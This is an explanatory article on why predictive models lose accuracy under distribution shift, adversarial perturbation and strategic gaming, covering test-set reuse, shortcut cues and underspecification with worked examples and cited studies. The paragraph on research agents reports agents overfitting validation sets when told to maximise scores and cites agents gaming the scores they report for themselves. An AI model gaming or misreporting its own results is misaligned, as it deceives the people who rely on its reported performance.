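# Why a Model's Accuracy May Not Carry Over: Changing Environments, Adversarial Attack and Gaming

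## What does a test score tell you about a model?

A predictive model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases. It uses the known facts about a new case to predict something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a scan shows a tumour. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on cases they set aside while building it. The model is then used at a later date, in a hospital or country that supplied none of the data, or among people who have reasons to fool it. In 2016 the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton used "transferability" for the question of whether a model stays accurate under such changes. Answering that question requires understanding what the original score measured.

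Most such models come from supervised learning. A training algorithm takes a large collection of pairs, each an input x with its correct answer, or label, y, and produces a function f that predicts the label of a new input. Developers shuffle the pairs and split them into a training set, which they give to the algorithm, and a test set, which they withhold. They need the test set because a program that stored the training pairs and looked up the answers would score 100% on the training set but could only guess the labels of new inputs.

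The procedure assumes that every case, past or future, is drawn independently from one fixed population P. This assumption is usually abbreviated "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Two scans of the same patient are not independent, and a new scanner or a new kind of patient means that cases are no longer identically distributed. Shuffling makes the training and test sets resemble each other, but it doesn't make either set resemble next year's cases.

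Hardt and Recht (2021), in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, give the standard definitions. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each prediction; the simplest charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the examples below all use it. The risk of a model is its expected loss over the population:

Risk(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

Here E means the average over P, so under the simple loss the risk is the share of the population that the model gets wrong. Nobody can compute it, because nobody holds the whole population. What a developer can compute is the same average over a finite sample S, called the empirical risk. Training pushes down the empirical risk on the training set, and a trivial identity shows what remains:

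Risk(f, P) = Risk(f, S) + [Risk(f, P) − Risk(f, S)]

The term in brackets is the generalisation gap, which developers estimate by subtracting the training error from the test error. For the program that memorises, the first term is zero and the gap is very large. But a small gap doesn't show that a model is good, because a model that gives everyone the same answer has a gap close to zero and is useless.

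### What a fresh test set guarantees

Take a finished model and n test cases that played no part in building it. Each case is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability equal to the risk, and the test error is the share of wrongs in n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far that share can stray:

Pr(|test error − Risk(f, P)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

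Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and n to 10,000 gives t = √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. If a model gets 9,200 of 10,000 fresh cases right, its developer can therefore estimate that its accuracy on P is between 90.6% and 93.4%. Ranges calculated this way miss the true accuracy for at most one test set in twenty. The developer doesn't need to know how the model works, how complicated it is or what P looks like.

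It is also a little cautious. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, which Lipton co-wrote, calculates how many test cases are needed to estimate the error to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The answer is about 10,000 by the usual bell-curve approximation and about 15,000 by a one-sided form of Hoeffding's bound. The approximation gives an even narrower range for accurate models, roughly half a point either way at 92% accuracy and 10,000 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, because precision grows with the square root of the number of cases.

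Risk is an average, though, so it doesn't show how a model's errors are distributed. A model with 8% error may spread its mistakes evenly, or it may be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 8% of P. Both models have the same risk, so the test score doesn't distinguish them unless someone breaks it down by group. The second model would be useless to a clinic that mainly treats that group.

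### Using the same test set again

The calculation assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the model. Developers who compare k models on one test set have k chances of a misleading score. If they fixed all k models in advance, the margin of error widens only a little. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses the general form of the bound, which gives a margin of √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n) for all the models at once. With n = 10,000 cases, that is 1.8 points for 20 models and 2.3 points for 1,000.

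Test scores become much less reliable when each one influences what the developer tries next. Hardt and Recht describe a simple way to abuse a test set with two possible labels. The developer generates k models that guess at random, keeps those that score above one half on the test set, and combines them by majority vote. The vote is still random guessing, so its expected error on new data is exactly one half, but its test error falls below one half by an amount that grows like √(k/n), where n is the number of test cases. On a rough calculation, 1,000 random guessers and 10,000 test cases yield a vote that scores about 57%. The excess of about 7 points is three times the margin of error that would cover 1,000 models fixed in advance. As k approaches n, there is no longer any guarantee that the test error is close to the error on new data.

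Researchers have reused popular test sets for years, but this mostly seems not to have badly inflated published scores. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image collections by repeating the original procedures. Every model scored lower on the new images, but newer models lost less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If overfitting through reuse had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost more, because their designers had had the most time to tune against the old test sets. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to a difference between the old and new images. For *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues studied over a hundred competitions on the Kaggle platform. They compared each competition's public ranking with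 its final ranking, which came from a separate test set used once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Part of the explanation may be that real developers do not behave like the voting scheme. They try similar models and mostly act on large improvements, so little information passes from the test set into the model. Bertran and colleagues tested a version of this idea on AI agents that do machine learning research. The agents could query a held-back validation set for scores up to several hundred times. On all eight datasets, their validation results stayed close to their results on data they had never queried. The models they found were no worse when each query returned only one bit, indicating whether the new model beat their best so far. When the researchers instead gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the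 validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

*AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on research agents in Kaggle-style competitions, in which picking each agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score would raise its medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The two causes offered are reuse of the validation set and agents gaming the scores they report for themselves. The figure probably overstates the harm, since choosing by test score also favors entries that happened to do well on the test set by luck.

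When a model is trained on text from across the web, an evaluator can no longer know what it saw in training, as Hardt points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). If the training data included the test questions, they are not fresh cases and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

### Four risks

If the test set is fresh, large and used only once, the developer knows Risk(f, P) to within about a percentage point. Three other quantities may matter more once the model is in use.

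One is the risk on a different population Q, which could be another hospital or the same hospital five years on. The formula is the same with Q in place of P:

Risk(f, Q) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

Another is the worst-case risk under small changes to the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define it by letting an adversary tamper with each case before the model sees it. The adversary may add any change δ up to a fixed size ε, the perturbation budget, and picks the one that hurts most, while the correct label stays as it was:

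WorstRisk(f, P, ε) = E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

The last is the risk after people have responded to the model. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call it performative risk. They write D(f) for the population that results from putting f to use:

Risk(f, D(f)) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D(f)

The model now affects both the loss and the population over which the loss is averaged. Adjusting the model to suit the population therefore changes the population, and the ordinary theory of risk minimisation does not cover this case.

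A low Risk(f, P) does not limit how high the other three can be. In a hypothetical example, half of a lender's applicants will repay and half will default. The lender records two numbers, a and b, for each applicant. Those who will repay have a = +0.01 and b = +1, and those who will default have a = −0.01 and b = −1. Model A approves anyone whose a is positive, and model B approves anyone whose b is positive. Neither model makes a mistake on this population.

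In a region where a has the opposite sign for each group and b is unchanged, Model A is wrong about everybody. In the original region, an adversary who can change each number by up to 0.02 can push a across zero in every case, but can't come close to doing the same for b. Applicants might also find out how the models work. Those who will default can then raise a by 0.02 at almost no cost, without becoming any likelier to repay, while raising b by 2 would cost them more than the loan is worth. If they raise a, Model A approves everyone and is wrong about half.

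| Quantity | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same population | Risk(f, P) | 0 | 0 |
| Different population | Risk(f, Q) | 1 | 0 |
| Worst case, ε = 0.02 | WorstRisk(f, P, ε) | 1 | 0 |
| After people respond | Risk(f, D(f)) | 0.5 | 0 |

No test set drawn from P, however large, can distinguish the two models, because they give the same answer on every case in it. Model B would also fail, just as badly, in a region where b changed sign.

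If the loss is always between 0 and 1, Risk(f, Q) is at most Risk(f, P) plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. This bound is useful only if the distance is known, and it can't be calculated from data from P alone. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight while the photographs stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the photographs. WorstRisk(f, P, ε) is never lower than Risk(f, P), because the adversary can choose to change nothing. A low worst-case risk therefore guarantees a low ordinary risk, but the reverse isn't true. Performative risk can be higher than ordinary risk, or lower if people's responses make the predictions come true.

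The boundaries between these cases are partly a matter of convention. D(f) is flexible enough that a 2026 survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, treats adversarial attacks as a special case of it. There is still a good reason to separate attacks from other responses to a model, because the adversary in the worst-case formula wants the model to be wrong, whereas a loan applicant wants a loan and may get one by becoming a better borrower.

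### Lipton's argument

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses these cases together. Lipton begins with the practice of measuring generalization by the gap between training and test performance on randomly split data, and objects that "humans exhibit a far richer capacity to generalize", applying learned skills in unfamiliar situations. He argues that models are already used in settings that require this capacity. Some environments change on their own, and others change because of the model, as when a hospital acts on a prediction that pneumonia patients with asthma are at low risk. In other settings, opponents can alter an image imperceptibly so that a model misclassifies it, or applicants work on their credit scores. Lipton notes that the image errors are not overfitting in the classical sense, since the models do well on fresh data from the same source. In the notation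 above, Risk(f, P) is low and WorstRisk(f, P, ε) is high.

Lipton, however, was asking why people want interpretable models, ones whose workings a person can follow, when the field had no agreed meaning for the term. He argued that the demand arises when test-set performance does not reflect the real consequences of deployment. Transferability is one of five such motives he lists, along with trust, causality, informativeness and fairness. He therefore discusses it through examples, without measurements, and does not claim that an interpretable model would transfer any better. The credit case suggests it might not, since the scoring company FICO gave interpretability as a reason for its choice of model, and Lipton reports that people game the scores successfully.

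The comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument because he cites no evidence for it, but it matters. If people keep their accuracy where models lose it, the losses come from how the models learn, and a better method might avoid them. If people lose it too, the losses may come partly from the tasks.

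## How far does accuracy fall when the data change?

Accuracy is an average over a population, so it can fall when the population changes even though the model stays exactly as it was. How far it falls, and whether anyone could have predicted the fall, depends on what changed. A population gives every pair of input x and label y a probability, which factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

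In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x), the chance of each label for a given input, stays the same. This happens when a hospital starts admitting older patients, provided that patients with the same records have the same prospects as before. In *label shift*, some labels become more common but the cases with each label look the same, as when an infection spreads but its symptoms don't change. In *concept shift*, P(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different answer. A concept shift that happens over time is called *concept drift*.

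Covariate shift alone can lower a model's accuracy, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose a model is correct for 95% of people in group A and 60% in group B, and the inputs show which group each person belongs to. The developer's data are 90% A and 10% B, and the new population is half and half. If accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy falls from 91.5% to 77.5%.

Old accuracy: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

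New accuracy: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

The model's overall accuracy falls by 14 points, even though its accuracy within each group stays the same. A developer who had broken the test score down by group could have calculated the lower figure in advance.

Label shift can make a model less useful without lowering its accuracy. Suppose a model detects 80% of sick patients and clears 95% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients are sick, its accuracy is 93.5% and about 64% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% are sick, its accuracy rises to nearly 95%, but only about 14% of its alarms are correct.

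Under concept shift, the old figures for each group no longer apply, so accuracy cannot be recalculated from them. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, note that robustness benchmarks, especially in vision, mostly test covariate shift. They argue that concept shift is far more common in tables of records, because important variables are missing or economic conditions change. Most of the measurements below come from images, so they may understate how far accuracy falls for a credit or hospital model.

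### Reweighting the old cases

When the shift is purely in the inputs, a developer can estimate the new risk from old labelled data. Importance weighting counts each old case according to how much more common such cases are in the new population Q:

Risk(f, Q) = E[w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P and w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

In the example, each case from A has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each case from B has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 40% = 22.5%, which corresponds to the accuracy of 77.5%. A training algorithm can use the same weights to fit a model to the new population. Estimating the weights requires only unlabelled inputs from Q. Under label shift, the weight depends only on the label and equals Q(y)/P(y), as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains.

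The method makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases determine the result. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of cases by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that rule, 1,000 test cases in the example count as about 360. If B had made up only 1% of the old data, they would count as about 40. If the old data had contained nobody from B, weighting could not correct for their absence.

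The problem gets worse with many input variables, because the weights have to reflect changes in every variable, including those unrelated to the label. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that a change in one irrelevant variable can make the estimate noisier even when the developer knows the weights exactly. Developers usually don't know them, but *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the theory assumes weights that are either known or limited in size. One compromise is to raise the weights to a power below one. A power of one half, for example, turns a weight of 50 into about 7. This reduces the noise but corrects only part of the shift. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on things the developer doesn't know, such as how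 severe the shift is.

### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do not assume that P(y | x) stays the same. Their bound covers every model f in a class H, which might be all the models that a given training method could produce. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, it reads:

Risk(f, Q) ≤ Risk(f, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

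Risk(f, P) is the ordinary risk, which a fresh test set estimates well.

The distance d(P, Q) is based on how often two models in H give different answers. It is twice the largest difference between that rate on P and that rate on Q, over all pairs of models. It ignores any difference between the populations that could not affect the models in H. Unlike the total variation distance, it can be estimated from unlabelled samples. In practice, a developer trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the best classifier of the right type does no better than chance, the distance is close to zero, and if it separates them perfectly, the distance is at its maximum. Finding the best classifier is usually computationally intractable, so developers use an approximation.

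The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on P and Q that any single model in H achieves. If λ is large, no model in H does well on both, so training on old data can't be expected to produce a good model for the new setting. Calculating λ requires labels from Q, which the developer doesn't have. In the earlier example of cats relabelled as dogs, a model that was perfect under the old labels has Risk(f, P) = 0, and d(P, Q) = 0 because the photographs haven't changed, yet the model is wrong about every photograph under the new labels. The bound still holds because any model that errs on a share e of the old cases errs on 1 − e of the new ones, which makes λ equal to 1.

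Even when λ is zero, the bound can be very loose. In the two-group example, if two models in H disagree about exactly the members of B, half the distance is 0.4, and the bound allows an error of 48.5% when the true error is 22.5%. The bound also adds an allowance for sampling error. For linear rules with nine inputs and 10,000 unlabelled cases from each population, this allowance is 57 percentage points at 95% confidence, and a million cases reduce it to about 7.

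A better algorithm cannot remove the need for these conditions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no method without labels from Q is guaranteed to succeed when the only conditions are covariate shift and either a small distance or a small λ. In one of their examples, the old cases sit at the odd-numbered points along a line and all have the label 0, while the new cases sit at the even-numbered points and all have the label 1. No input occurs in both populations, so P(y | x) never changes, and the distance shrinks towards zero as the points get closer together. Yet the best cut-off for the old cases gets almost every new case wrong. They argue that realistic data are often like this, because with many possible inputs the same one rarely turns up in both samples. They also found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available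 data, even though reweighting helps greatly in one and does great harm in the other.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, measure shift by Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability has to move to turn one population into the other. For ordinary training, their bound on the extra loss grows in proportion to that distance, and they give an example in which no slower growth is possible. Training against the worst population within a chosen radius of the training data reduces this term but adds another that grows with the radius. Choosing the radius well requires some knowledge of the shift.

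### The rebuilt test sets

These bounds allow almost any relation between old and new accuracy. The drops in accuracy that researchers have measured are much more regular, as the image test sets that Recht and colleagues rebuilt in 2019 show.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the researchers drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they took photographs from the website Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. At least ten paid workers judged whether each photograph showed its intended class. The researchers then picked 10,000 photographs for which the share of workers who said yes was roughly the same as for the originals.

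Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error on test sets of this size is about one point, so chance cannot explain the drops.

Small choices in building the test set greatly affected accuracy. When the researchers used the photographs that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet test. With photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points lower, and with the matched set it was 11.8 points lower. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source. The 14-point gap between the highest and lowest averages is about as large as the spread in accuracy among nearly all the neural networks in the study.

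Human accuracy seems to have fallen less, which gives some support to Lipton's comparison. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, average human accuracy was nearly the same on the old and new images, even for the images that were hardest for models. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) cite a later experiment in which people did about equally well on the original and rebuilt ImageNet tests.

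### Accuracy on the line

The new scores were almost a straight-line function of the old ones. On ImageNet, in percentages:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models in *Accuracy on the Line* and found the same pattern for photographs from other collections, satellite images from later years and some artificial distortions such as fog. The fit was close, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.996 on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 on the satellite images. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks. Training for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved a model along the line but not off it.

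The line fits best after a probit rescaling, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues offer a simple explanation of why a line might appear, in which each image has a difficulty, each model has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve, changing its centre or width keeps the models on a common line when their new probit accuracies are plotted against their old ones. This would also explain why better models lose fewer points. If the new images are harder by the same amount for every model, a shift that lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to 89% lowers another's from 70% to 55%.

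A model that loses fewer points may therefore just be a more accurate model. Taori and colleagues separate the two with a measure called *effective robustness*. They fit a curve β to ordinary models, which gives the new accuracy to expect from a given old accuracy, and subtract:

effective robustness = new accuracy − β(old accuracy)

On the ImageNet line above, a model that scores 80% on the old test should score 68.6% on the new one. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 percentage points.

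Few of the 204 ImageNet models tested had much effective robustness. Most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no benefit on natural shifts, and success against artificial distortions was a poor predictor of success on real new photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, though the results were mixed. Among the more accurate models, one trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, but another trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line. Positive effective robustness also doesn't always mean higher accuracy on the changed data. Models trained to resist adversarial attack had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of similar video frames. Yet in a comparison of models with the same architecture, they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than models trained in the ordinary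 way. Their effective robustness was positive because they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the line predicted even lower accuracy on those frames.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found a serious exception in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals that stain and photograph tissue differently. The task is to say whether a patch of an image contains tumour. Models that scored 95% at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Ordinary test scores would therefore tell a developer almost nothing about which of these models would work at the new hospital.

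The relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on new data can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. When they also corrupted each label with a probability of one half and trained until the models fitted every training label, the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on new data. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when training stopped short of fitting the corrupted labels.

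Their explanation is that a model can fit a wrong label only by giving weight to features unrelated to the right answer. Those weights do little harm until the irrelevant features shift. In a simplified linear version of the problem, adding noisy training data kept raising accuracy on ordinary data while accuracy on the shifted data fell. Labels are seldom as noisy as in the satellite experiment, but large datasets collected from the web contain errors, and more data of the same kind may not reduce the effect.

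A good fit can also be misleading. Mattioli and colleagues turned census records into text embeddings, the numerical summaries that a language model produces, and trained models on them to predict income. Many of the resulting models gave the same answer for everyone. Such a model's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is correct, so these models all fall at nearly the same point on the graph and can inflate the correlation. A high R² therefore needs to be checked against the individual predictions.

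### Large pretrained models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images to captions from the web and can sort photographs into ImageNet's classes without training on them. *Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists one version at 66.7% on ImageNet, 60.9% on the rebuilt test and 46.1% on sketches of the same classes. The line for older models predicts about 54% on the rebuilt test, so CLIP scores roughly 7 points above it, a larger gap than for any of the accurate models in the 2020 study on this test. This overstates CLIP's advantage a little, because its training data did not come from the same population as the original ImageNet images. After researchers tuned CLIP's prompts on labelled ImageNet images, its ImageNet score rose by 4.8 points but its score on sketches rose by only 1.9.

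Some of this apparent robustness may come from CLIP having seen many sketches in training. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches in LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train open versions of CLIP. ImageNet's training set had near-duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on a reduced version of LAION got 69% of the duplicated sketches right but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

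That comparison can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty, because unusual sketches may also be harder to recognize. The researchers therefore removed every training image that was more similar to a test image than any image in ImageNet's training set was, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall. Close overlap explains part of CLIP's advantage, and the variety of the remaining data probably explains much of the rest. Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on a model whose developer keeps its training data secret, so it is hard to say how far the result extends to newer systems.

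Larger models lose less accuracy when the data change, apparently because their ordinary accuracy is higher. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found this by testing image classifiers under gradually increasing changes. In one family of models, after controlling for ordinary accuracy, larger models were slightly less accurate on shifted images. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies a similar correction to language models, since those that do better on familiar data tend to do better on unfamiliar data too.

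Models that answer questions about images still do badly on some kinds of input. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions on which a misleading cue points to the wrong answer, and the best model it tested got 37.9% right. Newer models may well do better. A 2026 survey, *From Pixels to Prompts*, warns that models with strong scores on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts and documents. Unfamiliar images also affect models differently from images that are merely hard. In *OODBench* (2026), the patterns of losses on the two kinds of image had a correlation of −0.65, while the patterns on different samples of hard images had correlations above 0.9. The single scale of difficulty that would explain the straight line doesn't seem to fit these models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that targeted training can make such models more robust, though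 often with some drawbacks elsewhere.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Labels from a new setting are often slow or expensive to get, so researchers have looked for ways to predict accuracy from unlabelled inputs. One method finds the confidence threshold at which the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses many models instead. When the models' accuracies on old and new data lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree tend to lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on old data.

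Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They checked whether each method ranked the models correctly. A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and a negative correlation means the method tends to rank worse models higher.

| New data | What changed | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Methods above 0.7, of ten |
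|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Noise, blur and other distortions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam | New wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did well on artificial distortions, the main test in earlier studies. Yu and colleagues suggest that the changes of background were also easy because they mainly affected the inputs, not how the inputs relate to the labels. The agreement method failed on Camelyon17, where accuracy does not follow a line. The methods did worst on subgroups for which a shortcut, a cue that works in the training data but not elsewhere, points to the wrong label. Models tend to be confidently wrong about such cases, which misleads any method that relies on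 confidence.

It is easier to rank accuracies than to predict their values. *ALSA* (2025) reports that its method's average error stayed below 10 percentage points on every dataset tested, while each rival method exceeded that on at least one. Even an error of a few points could matter to a hospital. The paper also states that no method can be right under all conditions.

*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) uses no data from the new setting. Its score compares a model's outputs on two X-rays of the same patient with its outputs on X-rays of different patients, on the reasoning that a good model should change its answer less in the first case. Across 44 chest X-ray models, the score had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.86 with performance on three outside collections, but the models' ordinary test results tracked performance on those three collections at least as well. On a fourth collection,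 which covered only pneumonia, the score's correlation was 0.31, rising to 0.66 when it was calculated for pneumonia alone. The score added more for ImageNet models, where it still predicted accuracy on shifted images after they corrected for ordinary accuracy. Mahbub and Biswas acknowledge that the score can fail when the relation between inputs and labels changes.

A modest number of new labels avoids most of these difficulties. By Hoeffding's inequality, 400 labelled cases drawn at random from the new setting are enough to estimate a model's accuracy there to within about 7 points, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The new labels can also be used for training. Ben-David and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the error on plentiful old data and the error on scarce new data. In their experiments on classifying reviews by sentiment, an intermediate weighting did better than using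 either source alone or weighting every case equally.

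## Why do models rely on cues that do not carry over?

A model can lower its training error by using any cue that predicts the label, whether the cue is a sign of disease or a mark that one hospital's technicians leave on their X-rays. The better predictor lowers the error more, even if it is the technicians' mark. Some of these cues are shortcuts that stop working in other settings, and testing on an ordinary test set can't show which.

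Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a model can use two cues to diagnose it, a shadow on the lung and the type of scanner. Going by the shadow is right 85% of the time everywhere. Going by the scanner is right 95% of the time in the training data, because the ward with the sickest patients has its own machine. At the hospital that will use the model, it is right only 10% of the time. The errors from the two cues are independent.

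| Model | Test accuracy | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow only | 85% | 85% |
| Scanner only | 95% | 10% |
| Best combination on the training data | 95% | 10% |

The best way to combine independent cues is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right. That gives ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for the scanner and ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.7 for the shadow. The combined model therefore follows the scanner whenever the two disagree, so adding the shadow doesn't change its decisions. A second stable cue, as accurate as the shadow and independent of it, would help, because the two stable cues have a combined weight of 3.5 and outweigh the scanner when they agree. The model would then score 96.5% on the test set and about 75% in use, still below the 85% it would get without the scanner.

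A larger test set of the same kind would only make the developer more confident that the scanner is the better cue. Cases from the new hospital would be far more useful. If they made up a share m of the data, relying on the scanner would give the right answer in a fraction 0.95(1 − m) + 0.10m of cases, which falls below the shadow's 85% once m passes about 12%. Above that share, the best rule uses the shadow, unless the model can also identify which hospital an image came from.

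A model may rely on a shortcut even when a stable cue would classify every case correctly. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, attribute this to the way training corrects errors. With the usual loss for classifiers, each training case changes the model's output in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If a shortcut raises p from 50% to 99% on most cases, those cases have only a fiftieth of their earlier effect, so they do little to make the model learn the stable cue. The model can then memorise the few cases on which the shortcut fails. In a simulation with about a thousand irrelevant features, one feature could classify every case correctly and a shortcut was right 90% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method, kept significant weight on the shortcut until it had thousands of training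 cases.

### Equal scores, different models

Sometimes a model can score equally well on the test using either cue. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many models with equally good test scores. The two lending models described earlier are an extreme case, since they agree on every applicant in the original population. An arbitrary detail, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, may then determine how the model behaves elsewhere.

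Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person is infectious. Early case counts reveal only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and under 5% with the second.

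D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a common image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Ordinary accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict how well it would do. Copies of a larger model pretrained on 300 million images varied less on pixelated images (0.8 points) but more on low-contrast ones (1.9 points, against 0.8 for the smaller model). Accuracy varied much less on real photographs of objects in unusual positions, with standard deviations of 0.2 points for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger.

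This is consistent with the straight lines that relate old accuracy to new. Those lines are fitted to models whose ordinary accuracies differ widely, so a scatter of two percentage points is barely visible. The scatter matters to a developer choosing among models that score about the same.

Linear models can have this problem too. The researchers built 1,000 of them to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each model could use a different one from the same cluster while losing almost no ordinary accuracy. The models' performance on British people had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with their performance on people from other backgrounds.

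Underspecification is in one way easier to deal with than the scanner example, where giving up the shortcut lowers test accuracy by 10 points. If many models tie on the ordinary test, a developer can pick the one that behaves best on additional tests without losing any accuracy, but someone has to think of those tests.

### Models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

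A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The network probably achieved much of the higher figure by telling the hospitals apart. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% in Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% in NIH's, so ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from each. The pneumonia model's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, both lower than in Indiana. The pooled score had therefore overstated how well the model detected pneumonia even at the hospitals it was trained on.

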